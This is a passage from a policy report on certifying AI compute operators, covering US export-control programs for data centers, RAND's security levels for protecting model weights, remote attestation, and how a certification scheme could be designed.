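The committee looked at the operator's record on export controls, its ability to prevent diversion of chips, its relationships with US and foreign companies, and the host country's own export controls. It could ask for a site visit before deciding. If it approved the operator, BIS sent a letter listing the items the operator could receive and any conditions, such as barring people who worked for blacklisted companies or limiting the computing power it sold to countries of concern. A rejected operator could still apply for ordinary licenses.

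After approval, the operator reported to BIS twice a year on its chip inventory, when the chips had arrived and who had received them, and how it and each of its customers were using them. It had to report significant changes promptly and let US officials inspect its records on site. BIS could suspend or revoke the status.

The 2024 rule did not require an independent assessor, so officials from four departments would have had to judge an operator's security from its own documents and any visits they could make. This may have been manageable, since BIS expected only ten applications.

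### FedRAMP High and the additions

The January 2025 rule specified the security standard in BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. The standard starts from the controls for FedRAMP High, the program's strictest level at the time, and adds nine more from the same NIST catalog. These include round-the-clock guards, a security operations center, and penetration tests in which testers try to get past the building's physical barriers. The table shows the main requirements BIS added to the FedRAMP controls.

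| Area | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Buildings | No windows in server areas, and either a roving guard patrol or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response |
| Chips | Procedures to prevent seizure, a security plan for shipments, reports of theft or loss within 30 days, and verifiable disposal |
| Staff | No unescorted access for people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country, and extra vetting for people who had worked for companies based there |
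| Suppliers | No dependence on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in those countries |
| Owners | No ownership, control or influence from those countries |
| Use | No training of the most advanced models outside allied countries without permission, and no support for human rights abuses |
| Model weights | Storage on devices that no other organization uses, and limits on how fast data can leave through any interface |

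Some of these overlap with the FedRAMP controls, which already cover staff screening and tampering. The biggest difference is that BIS treated the chips themselves as something to protect. FedRAMP assessors consider whether an intruder could read an agency's data from a server, while BIS also considered whether someone could steal the server on its way from the factory or a host government could confiscate it.

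An accredited FedRAMP assessor had to attest every year that the site met the NIST controls, and BIS accepted only assessors that had already taken a provider through FedRAMP High. The operator did not need FedRAMP approval, so a neocloud with no federal customers could have qualified without a sponsor. This is a sensible design because it reuses FedRAMP's standard and trained assessors without making operators join its queue. But the export regulations then have to be updated when FedRAMP changes, and they still referred to High after FedRAMP had replaced it with Class D.

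### Universal and national status

The same January 2025 rule, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to ship advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world but exempted 18 close allies. It also split the data center program in two.

Companies based in the United States or certain allied countries could seek universal status. This single authorization would let them build data centers around the world, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Companies based elsewhere, except in arms-embargoed countries, could seek national status, which applied to one country at a time. *New BIS License Types C76* says applicants for national status had to own their computing capacity, which would have excluded neoclouds that resell other companies' chips. The applicant's government also needed a formal arrangement with the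 United States, and the operator could lose its status if either side ended it.

A universal holder could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one of those other countries. An American holder also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million advanced chips could therefore put up to 70,000 in Malaysia and up to 250,000 in all non-allied countries combined. The White House said that a national holder could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years.

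These limits were a policy about where the world's computing power should be, rather than about operators' security, but they were attached to a certificate that was otherwise about trustworthiness. An operator that reached its 7% limit in one country would have been refused there even if its security had not changed.

### The withdrawal

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told officials not to enforce it. According to Kharon, the department argued that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

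The rule's security requirements were still in the regulations in August 2026, 15 months after Commerce said it would drop the rule. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Around the same time, reporters described draft rules for very large chip purchases. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that the situation left companies to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance.

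BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, and confirmed in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the rule "has never been enforced". It is less clear what happened to the original 2024 program, which was a separate rule. Gayed (2026) reports in an investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, that BIS also removed the data center framework from the section of the regulations that had created it, but BIS did not mention the 2024 program in its summary of the changes.

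### Whether BIS approved any data centers

There is no clear sign that BIS ever approved a data center. BIS promised in *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) to list each approved data center in the regulations by name and location, so any approval should appear there. The program had no approved operators when BIS announced it, and the 2026 rescission summary doesn't mention any. That omission is weak evidence, because BIS had no particular reason to include them.

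There also appear to be no published figures on how many operators applied or how long decisions took. Decisions would probably have been slow, since four departments had to agree and another government had to provide assurances, but ten applicants a year would not have created a queue like FedRAMP's.

### Licenses with conditions

Without a working program, BIS went back to deciding on individual sales and attaching conditions to them. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. It said the approvals depended on strict security and reporting requirements. Validated end users would have had to accept similar terms, but these apply to one buyer and one deal, and other customers of those companies can't easily learn what the government checked.

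A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register let BIS consider some chip sales to China case by case. The buyer must have adequate security procedures and screen its customers to stop barred parties from using the chips remotely. An independent lab in the United States must test the chips before they ship. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.

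The November 2026 rule requires exporters to get a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for chips to be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The exemption depends on where the parent company is based, not on the security of the site, so a badly run American data center in Malaysia can receive chips more easily than a well-run Malaysian one. The validated end user program could have handled such cases better.

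Second, the rule covers remote access. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), so a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could legally rent one in another country. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power. An older White House estimate equated 26.9 million units with about 1,700 advanced chips, so the threshold is about 760 chips of that generation. BIS adds up the computing power of linked data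 centers, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between them.

Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media.

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, has a different purpose from the data center program, though it is sometimes mentioned as its successor. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and security measures for sale abroad, and the government helps finance and promote the ones it selects. The companies must still follow export controls. The program could encourage good security by favoring packages that include it, but it does not certify the operator that runs the hardware.

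### The case for vetting once

BIS argued that one thorough review up front could replace many individual licenses. This is the same idea as FedRAMP's "do once, use many times", applied to shipments instead of agencies. The argument is strong for data centers because operators buy chips repeatedly as they expand and replace old generations. A review of the whole operation can also examine things that are hard to judge from a single sale, such as staff vetting and the customer list. An operator with a standing approval can plan a site, or borrow money to build it, with more confidence that the chips will arrive.

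That confidence depends on the approval lasting, and the record is discouraging. Samsung and SK hynix chip factories in China had held the older kind of validated end user status, which let them import American equipment without individual licenses. In 2025 BIS ended this arrangement, calling it a loophole and pointing out that no American-owned factory had the same privilege. The factories had 120 days to apply for licenses. BIS did not base the decision on any violation by the companies. A government can reasonably change its policy, but operators will probably value an approval less if they can lose it for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

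Initial approval has the same problem. An operator needs its own government's cooperation and the votes of four US departments, and none of them has to decide on security alone. The November 2026 rule shows that decisions can be made outside the office that runs the program. BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Some discretion is unavoidable because the program exists to serve foreign policy. But a lab that wants to know whether an operator can protect its weights would learn little from a decision that also depended on diplomacy.

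The paperwork could also be heavy. BIS counted the ten expected applications under an existing estimate of 29.4 minutes per submission, or about five hours for all ten. That must be too low for an application with a customer list, a network description and half a dozen security plans. The roughly $2 million cost of FedRAMP approval is a more realistic guide, since the 2025 version of the Validated End User program used almost the same controls and assessors. A cost like that would be hardest on a small operator outside the United States with one site.

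### Checking chips after they ship

The program was weakest after the chips were delivered. Under the 2025 requirements, an operator had to send BIS a full count of its chips each February and August. A dishonest operator that sold a rack just after the February report would not have to account for it until August, and could then falsely report that it still had the chips. An independent assessor attested to the security controls each year, but auditing the chip counts was up to BIS.

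Automatic location checks could close part of this gap. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a key built into the hardware. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometers away. Using several servers in different places would narrow down the chip's location. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, proposed requiring location verification on advanced chips within six months of becoming law. It would also require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved somewhere it shouldn't be.

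Such a check would show that a chip registered in Malaysia had not gone to Beijing, but not whether it had crossed the border to Singapore. It would also depend on the key staying secret and on operators keeping their chips connected, although BIS could treat a chip that stops responding as a reason to inspect. It would not help with remote access, because a rented chip stays at its registered location. Finding out who is using the chip requires checking the operator's customers, including who owns them, and the November 2026 rule leaves that mainly to operators and exporters.

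## Security levels for AI data centers

Chip exporters mainly want to know where the chips are and who is using them. An AI lab that rents those chips also worries that someone will steal its model or tamper with it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the nonprofit research organization RAND, defines five levels of security against model theft. Comparing FedRAMP with these levels shows how much of a lab's risk a government cloud certificate does not cover.

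### What an AI data center has to protect

A model's weights, a few terabytes of files, may be the most valuable thing in an AI data center. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, and the weights are the product of that spending. A thief who has them needs little more than enough chips to run the model, and can use it without the lab's restrictions or monitoring. The company can't undo a leak by replacing the weights, as it could with a password.

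During training, the system regularly saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the partly trained model, so that a long run can restart after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and found that existing standards don't adequately cover access to checkpoints or their integrity.

AI accelerators work differently from ordinary servers. Thousands of them exchange data constantly during training, so most of the traffic stays inside the cluster and never passes the firewalls at its edge. According to the foundation, the networks that link accelerators have no points for inspecting this traffic. Shutting down a cluster to investigate is also expensive. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards body NIST, explains that hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes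 hourly. Some chips also give wrong answers without reporting an error. An operator could therefore mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault.

Each server also contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine, change its settings and update its firmware remotely. It runs independently of the server's operating system, so security software on the server may not detect what it does. An attacker who controls it may be able to plant code that remains after the operating system is reinstalled or the disk is replaced. The foundation warns that a break-in to this management layer can spread across a whole cluster.

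Many operators rent one cluster to several customers. If an operator doesn't properly clear a chip's memory between jobs, the next customer may be able to read the previous customer's data. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which users want to protect their data, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator wants protection from both.

Many outsiders handle the equipment before and after it arrives. Manufacturers, shippers, builders and repair technicians could alter a server or a building. Operators have few suppliers to choose from, so they have less leverage when they ask for better security. Guo and Tomlinson add that AI agents with access to internal systems are now a kind of insider.

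### RAND's scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI labs, and identified 38 ways to steal AI model weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff. It sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers in the third group.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
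|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Login with a second factor, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or opportunistic efforts | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, approval by several people for sensitive access |
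| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, weights encrypted even while in use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The required number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

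The operator's building and hardware start to matter most at SL4. RAND says a lab at this level can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, which may change how companies set up data centers. A lab could reach SL2 largely by choosing a good cloud provider and managing its own accounts well, but it can't add hardware limits to servers that someone else owns unless the owner agrees.

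RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND described its lists as information for security teams, "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". In 2024, it said that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

### Work on the highest levels

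The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers the parts that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. The draft assumes attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Contributors included the security chiefs of OpenAI and the GPU cloud Fluidstack, although the draft doesn't necessarily represent their views.

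Under the draft, systems that handle the weights sit in "weight enclaves" within a larger network that has no outside connections. Each enclave stays in one facility and runs only code that the lab has tested and signed. The rooms follow US government rules for buildings that hold top-secret intelligence, with shielding against radio leaks and a ban on wireless devices. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors. Two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times, and they escort everyone else, including repair technicians.

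The draft also relies on capping how fast data can leave an enclave. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes over an ordinary data center connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the hardware lets out only one megabyte per second, copying them takes at least 23 days, even if the thief uses the entire connection. The capped connection could still carry roughly 250,000 tokens of text per second, at about four characters per token.

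The cap on outbound data works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, as the draft acknowledges. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and inexpensive, while others thought they would add little security and seriously hinder legitimate work. The arithmetic supports the first group for a site that produces mostly text. Training one model across several sites is much harder under a cap, because the sites have to exchange huge amounts of data. The draft would send anything above the cap on encrypted drives, and it leaves open whether long-distance links are safe. Another open question is whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

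RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* addresses only how to run a finished model securely. It proposes separate compartments connected by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. The design's fixed software and limited connectivity would be a serious problem for researchers but less so for a site that only answers queries.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five security levels to research ideas, which a person can leak in a short conversation. Operators can do less to prevent this kind of theft than the theft of model weights, because most of the ideas are in the lab's code and documents or known to its staff. An operator's certificate would therefore do better to focus on weights.

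### What NIST has published

Guo and Tomlinson's July draft is NIST's most direct guidance on AI data centers so far. It recommends extensive logging, human approval for critical actions, continuous checks on every user and device, and hardware that protects data while a chip is processing it. It covers only the computing environment, and NIST is dealing separately with buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and staff. Its recommendations are too general for an assessor to easily mark as passed or failed, and it says that established standards specifically for AI data center security are lacking.

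NIST is also working on overlays for AI systems, which add to or adjust the controls in its catalog. The foundation recommends the same method for AI data centers, starting from the catalog's high-impact baseline, and the SL5 draft already uses it. A certification program that took this approach could, like the 2025 export rule, use FedRAMP's existing assessors.

### What the labs say

In May 2025 Anthropic described new protections for its model weights against non-state attackers. They included controls on outgoing data and a requirement that two people authorize sensitive actions. Protection against non-state attackers corresponds to security level 3 (SL3) at most on RAND's scale, because SL4 begins with state attackers.

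Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could do the work of leading AI research teams or replace rare experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons. The company says it can't commit to following this recommendation alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains the company's argument that it might fall behind less careful rivals. If that argument is right, a certificate that every large lab demanded from its suppliers would reduce the problem, because no lab would bear the extra cost alone.

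Anthropic's own plans have become more specific. In October 2026, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) added goals for physical security at data centers and for the platforms its models run on, which Anthropic said mattered more as it built its own sites. In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of one, though without physical security to match, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had also built a tool that checks whether a model's output came from a specific set of weights, which could reveal that someone had swapped or altered the model.

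OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* asked infrastructure companies for hardware that protects model weights during use, guaranteed separation between customers, and audits specific to AI. OpenAI cites more conventional standards for its own controls. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, these include ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type II, neither of which was written for AI training.

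Neither lab appears to publish its full requirements for cloud suppliers, or to say which suppliers meet which level. Thiergart said in a talk, *Security*, that labs' current levels aren't public. There are good reasons to keep some details from attackers, but the secrecy means that a smaller lab can't copy the terms a larger one negotiated.

### FedRAMP High compared with SL3 and SL4

At security level 3 (SL3), RAND asks for the 110 NIST requirements that US defense contractors must meet, or an equivalent. RAND's SL4 adds about 40 measures, including compliance with FedRAMP High, now called Class D. The table compares the levels on six groups of measures.

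| | FedRAMP High | SL3 adds | SL4 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Strict access rules for the whole system, but none specific to weights | Copy-resistant software, dedicated devices, approval by several people | Isolated storage, specialized hardware at every outside connection, encryption during use |
| Outgoing data | Monitoring and filtering at the network's edge | Limits on queries per account | Limits on output built into hardware |
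| Hardware supply | Supplier reviews, checks for tampering and counterfeits | Supplier security that matches the lab's own | Audits of the source code behind the hardware |
| Staff | Background screening | A program to detect insider threats | Occasional integrity tests, vetting of investors |
| Buildings | Controlled entry, visitor records, alarms | Frequent sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | More guards, no personal devices near the weights |
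| Attack testing | Penetration tests and red team exercises | An elite outside team with access to designs and code, attempts to break into the building | Repeated attempts to steal the weights, testers with experience of intelligence agencies |

The columns overlap most on hardware supply and buildings, where FedRAMP High already requires a lot. It requires much less on access to model weights and outgoing data. An operator could pass every FedRAMP High control without anyone testing whether a thief could copy a model out of the building.

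A certification for compute operators would have to list model weights and checkpoints as assets to protect, including those that belong to private labs. Otherwise, an assessor has little reason to check where copies are kept. The certification would also need requirements for outgoing data and tests that try to get a dummy model of realistic size out of the data center. It would need to treat the management network as one of the most sensitive systems on the site, check that chips retain no data from one customer to the next, and cover the technicians and suppliers who handle the machines.

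A certificate couldn't state that an operator meets a full RAND security level, because the levels cover everything that protects a model. Much of SL3 and SL4 depends on the lab, such as which employees can use the weights and what software they use. The operator's guards can't protect a copy of the weights on a researcher's laptop. A certificate could instead cover the operator's share of a level and list what the lab still has to do.

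### Remote attestation

A lab can't watch every server that it rents, but some chips can give it evidence about themselves. Remote attestation is a statement signed by hardware that lets a distant party check what equipment and software is running. It typically works like this:

1. As the chip starts up, a protected part of it records a fingerprint of each piece of firmware, a short code that changes if anyone alters the firmware.
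2. The lab sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old statement.
3. The chip signs the number, the fingerprints and its current settings with a secret key built into the hardware.
4. The lab, or a service it trusts, uses the manufacturer's records to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip. It also compares the fingerprints with those of approved firmware.
5. If everything matches, the lab sends the key that decrypts its weights through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected hardware.

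The final step relies on confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. If it works as intended, the operator's own administrators can't read the model weights even though they control the server. This would be especially useful to a lab considering a neocloud with no track record. Attestation, which relies on a signature from the chip, also avoids a weakness of the automated checks in FedRAMP 20x, because malware that falsifies a server's reports shouldn't be able to forge that signature.

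The attestation signature does not prove where the chip is. That would require a timing check like those proposed for exported chips. Attestation also does not show whether the building has guards or who is renting the machines.

Checking a chip's firmware fingerprint and startup record has technical limits. Approved firmware can contain a flaw, and its fingerprint will still match. The startup record may not reveal a later attack. Anyone who altered the chip's design or manufacture could install a back door that defeats all these protections, so the lab has to trust the manufacturer and its suppliers.

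Physical attacks are the most serious limit on certification. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial chips' security models exclude such attacks. Data must be unencrypted inside a chip while it computes, and an operator possesses the machines for years. The draft also notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on protections in the server's main processor, which gives an attacker another target. Ascend-CC, a research design, removes the need to trust the main processor. Even approved programs can leak data if someone combines them in an unexpected way. Labs could restrict chips to a small set of verified programs, but this would complicate the work.

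Inspections can catch some of what attestation misses, such as opened servers, missing seals and unknown devices. Attestation checks the firmware on thousands of chips, more than an inspector has time to examine. The draft recommends testing a sample of new accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that they block the host server's access, produce valid signatures and reject unsigned code. A certifier could run the same tests on chips already in use.

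### Whether anyone can audit the levels

An assessor can check whether a door has a lock, but not whether a data center would survive an attack by a foreign intelligence agency. Public records can't show this either, for the same reasons that they can't show whether FedRAMP approval reduces breaches. Two competent assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a site meets SL4, since RAND's own experts disagreed about what SL4 requires. A site could also stop meeting a security level without changing at all. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also led RAND's study, expects AI models to help less well-resourced attackers, so a site that met SL3 in 2024 might not meet it now.

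When a security level is defined by the type of attacker a data center should withstand, the attacker explains why each requirement is on the list, and assessors check the requirements. Whether a data center "withstands criminal groups" is a judgment, but an assessor can test the rule "two people must approve any export of weights" by trying to export a file alone. The SL5 draft already turns its goals into additions to specific NIST controls. A RAND study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries found that effective programs need clear requirements, a way to verify them, enforcement, and institutions able to run them. A scale of attackers supplies none of these by itself, but it gives the people writing the requirements a shared target.

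Certifiers can also base attack tests on the scale. At SL3, a certifier could give a skilled team an ordinary employee's login, a fixed budget and several weeks to steal a dummy model. The site fails if the team succeeds, but an unsuccessful attempt is weaker evidence that the site is secure, because a real attacker might have more time or a better method.

This reply is convincing for SL3, where the experts mostly disagreed about details and private testers can imitate the attackers reasonably well. It is weaker for SL4, because few private teams can imitate a state attacker. RAND expects labs to need help from national security agencies to implement the SL5 measures, and assessors would probably need the same help to test them. A private certifier could therefore confirm that an operator has installed the SL4 measures and resisted a particular set of tests, but it couldn't promise that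 the operator would keep out a state attacker.

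## Designing a certification for AI compute operators

The table compares the programs that a compute certification could borrow from. Several of the times and costs are estimates.

| Program | Who decides | Time | Cost to the provider | Monitoring | Sanction | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP Rev5 | FedRAMP, after a sponsoring agency accepts the risk | Two to three years until 2025, a year or more since | About $2 million, plus upkeep | Monthly scans, yearly assessment | Revocation | Approved Microsoft's GCC High without a full review |
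| FedRAMP 20x | FedRAMP | 3 to 12 months for Classes B and C | $100,000 to $200,000 | Frequent automated checks | Revocation | Closed so far to operators that own their servers |
| France (SecNumCloud) | ANSSI | About four years for S3NS, including building the service | High | Conditions attached to an approval | Loss of qualification | Few providers to choose from |
| Australia since 2020 | Each agency | No central queue | The assessor's fee | Left to each agency | An agency stops buying | Agencies repeat each other's work |
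| US defense (CMMC) | The hired assessor at Level 2 | Six to nine months' wait for an assessor, by one firm's account | Up to about $118,000 for the assessment alone | Yearly affirmation, new assessment every three years | Loss of contracts | Suspended before outside certification became mandatory |
| Validated end user (data centers) | Four US departments, unanimously | No published record | Probably close to FedRAMP's | Chip reports twice a year, site inspections | Suspension or revocation | No sign that it approved anyone |

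These programs can cut off a provider, but there is no clear case of one doing so over poor security when many customers depended on the provider. A compute certification should plan for that situation from the start, including when choosing what to certify.

### Site, company or service

The Carnegie Endowment notes that cloud certifications can apply to a whole provider or to individual services. FedRAMP and ANSSI certify services, which suits software. BIS's validated end user program for data centers is designed to approve specific sites, which suits chips because the guards, locks and machines are all in one place. But a site review alone would miss weaknesses in shared systems, such as the sign-in system exploited in the 2023 email theft.

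The best arrangement is probably to certify each site separately and conduct a single company-wide review of the systems and staff that can access every site. An operator with ten sites would then not have to repeat the company review for each one. A reseller that owns no hardware could go through the company review alone, and its public listing would name the certified sites where it rents.

FedRAMP's *Certification Data Sharing* (2026) requires providers to publish a list of covered services detailed enough for customers to understand without asking for more information. A compute program could publish a list of certified sites. If only some data halls at a site qualify, the list would name those halls. Operators would also have to tell each lab which hall its work runs in.

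A size threshold matters only if certification becomes compulsory. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a US bill, defined a covered data center partly by a minimum capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A site would need 100,000 chips performing 10^15 operations per second each to reach that capacity, which would exclude most neocloud sites. If chips became five times faster, a site with 20,000 of them would reach the threshold, so a threshold like this needs regular updates.

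### Number of tiers

FedRAMP has four classes and RAND's scale has five levels, but there are few enough compute operators that a certification program could start with two tiers. Each extra tier needs its own baseline, and a small lab has to understand what the tier means.

The entry tier would rely on an existing audit, attestation records from the chips and a verified list of equipment. It would expire after two years. The full tier would cover the operator's share of the requirements for RAND's SL3. A tier for SL4 could come later, if national security agencies agree to help with testing.

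The entry tier needs a name that makes clear it is not full approval, with the expiry date beside it. Agencies and defense contractors adopted GCC High even though FedRAMP listed it only as "in process."

### Who writes the standard

The quickest starting point is the NIST catalog, because assessors already know it. The Foundation for American Innovation, which favors this approach, analyzed only training sites with one owner and one tenant. Clusters shared by several customers need additional rules. NIST's draft on AI data centers responds to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which requested standards for high-security sites, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

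General standards take years to finalize, so a smaller committee should maintain the AI-specific additions and be able to change them within weeks. Labs have the strongest reason to want strict rules because their weights are at risk. But Google and SpaceX are both labs and operators, and they might prefer rules that are expensive for their rivals, so no single group should hold a majority of the committee's votes.

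### Who selects and pays assessors

Assessors raised doubts about Microsoft through a private FedRAMP channel, which suggests that assessment firms may hesitate to criticize a client in writing. The audited company often controls the evidence too. According to Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, auditors usually check a small sample of material that their client supplied.

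A compute program could assign assessors from an accredited pool and pay them from a fund financed by set fees from operators. The assessor would choose what to sample. If 60 sites a year needed assessments at $500,000 each, $30 million a year would pass through the fund, three times FedRAMP's 2026 budget. Someone would have to manage the assessors' contracts, and operators could not shop around for a lower price, but these drawbacks are reasonable to accept in return for reports that buyers can believe.

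Finding assessors with the right expertise is a harder problem. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) discloses that the firm's national security practice is the Commerce Department's approved security consultant for a GPU deployment at KAUST, a Saudi university. While at another firm, the same team helped design part of the security framework at G42, an Emirati operator. The firm deserves credit for the disclosure, but the team's overlapping roles show how few specialists there are. A program could ban firms from assessing anything they helped design in the past two years, but it might have to train new assessors before it could enforce the ban.

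### Deadlines for decisions

Unlike FedRAMP during the GCC High review, a compute program could give itself 90 days to decide on a complete package and give the operator 30 days to answer each question.

If an operator misses a deadline, its application should lapse. If the program misses one, it should refund the fee and send the case to an outside panel that has 30 days to decide. Approving the application automatically at that point would reward operators for overwhelming reviewers with paperwork, and refusing it automatically would punish them for the program's delays.

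The program also needs enough reviewers. If 150 sites each needed a review every three years, the program would conduct 50 reviews a year. At 480 hours each, the time FedRAMP spent on GCC High, those reviews would take 24,000 hours a year, the work of about 15 full-time reviewers. That is affordable, and hiring them before applications open would be much cheaper than clearing a backlog afterward.

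### Automated evidence and inspection

Automated checks suit anything that software can observe directly, such as login methods, network settings and firmware. But someone still has to examine the software first, because a software fingerprint is meaningful only when it is tied to something like an audit, as Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* explains. A public log of approved software also prevents an operator from secretly installing a malicious version. An assessor could therefore examine the firmware once, and remote attestation could confirm every day that thousands of chips still run it.

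Inspectors have to check the rest, including the building, the repair staff and whether the chips are there. They can look for a random sample of the chips instead of counting every one. If an operator had secretly sold 200 of its 20,000 chips, an inspector who looked for 300 chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The sample must be drawn from the manufacturer's sales records, since the operator could leave the sold chips off its own list.

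FedRAMP requires providers that host their own evidence to save a snapshot of it with each quarterly report, and to tell FedRAMP within five business days if they refuse an agency access. An AI compute operator's customers may also be its rivals, so refusals could be more common. The program should keep its own copy of each snapshot, which would also stop an operator from changing its records after a breach.

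### Incident reports and new reviews

Operators can't report incidents consistently without shared definitions. The foundation asks for a common vocabulary for events such as stolen weights, altered checkpoints and sabotaged training runs. A certified operator should report these events to the affected customers and the program, whether or not government data is involved.

The June 2026 rules also address outages by requiring providers in Classes B to D to publish at least 30 days of availability history on a page that still works when the main service is down. A lab could use the same information to compare compute operators.

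After each serious breach, an assessor other than the one that approved the site should review the failed systems and everything connected to them. An operator that expects to lose its certificate over any breach has a strong reason to hide one, so late or false reports should bring heavier penalties than the breach itself. Customers also need their own access logs, because a customer may notice a theft before the operator does, as the State Department did in 2023.

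### Recognition of other certificates

FedRAMP accepts a SOC 2 report only for its entry class. A compute program could go a little further by reusing individual findings, such as those on staff background checks or visitor controls, if the earlier assessor tested those controls within the past year. It should do its own tests of the management network, outgoing data limits and the clearing of chips between customers, because ordinary audits are unlikely to cover them in enough depth.

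The same approach could work between countries. Governments that disagree about which companies to trust, as they did over the EU's cloud scheme, could still accept each other's measurements, such as whether a test team managed to copy a dummy model out of the building.

### Support for small operators

Fees could rise with the number of chips, so that large operators cover more of the program's fixed costs. Certifying landlords could help more. If six neoclouds rent space in one building and each check of its physical security costs $100,000, certifying the landlord once instead of checking the building for each tenant would save them a total of $500,000.

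Small operators also need a route that doesn't depend on finding a sponsor. FedRAMP now offers one for all but its highest class, according to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP ATO for AI Platforms*. A compute program could drop the sponsor requirement for every tier.

### Ownership as a separate finding

Australia's separate scheme for ownership is a better model here than France's combined test, because buyers' preferences differ. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the American AI Exports Program favor cloud services run by US operators over sales of hardware alone, partly because it considers those services more secure. Some foreign buyers would rather buy the hardware than use a cloud service run by a US operator.

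The program should therefore verify the facts without judging them. The public listing would name the owners, the countries whose courts can issue orders to the operator, and the places where people with remote access work. Each buyer could then apply its own rule, and a refusal on security grounds would mean the same thing everywhere.

### Making revocation credible

FedRAMP's reviewers approved GCC High partly because a refusal would have affected agencies that already used it. A compute program would face the same pressure unless it limited how much customers could depend on an operator before approval and made sure they could leave afterward.

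The program can set conditions for the operator, though it can't limit what customers buy. An operator in the entry tier might agree to rent no more than a quarter of its chips to customers that require certification, and to let those customers leave without penalty if the operator fails to reach the full tier in time.

The best objection to these limits is that new operators often borrow against long contracts with large customers, and lenders dislike contracts that customers can cancel. One compromise is a long contract that starts with a quarter of the chips and expands automatically on full approval. The lender could then see all the expected revenue and the one condition attached to it.

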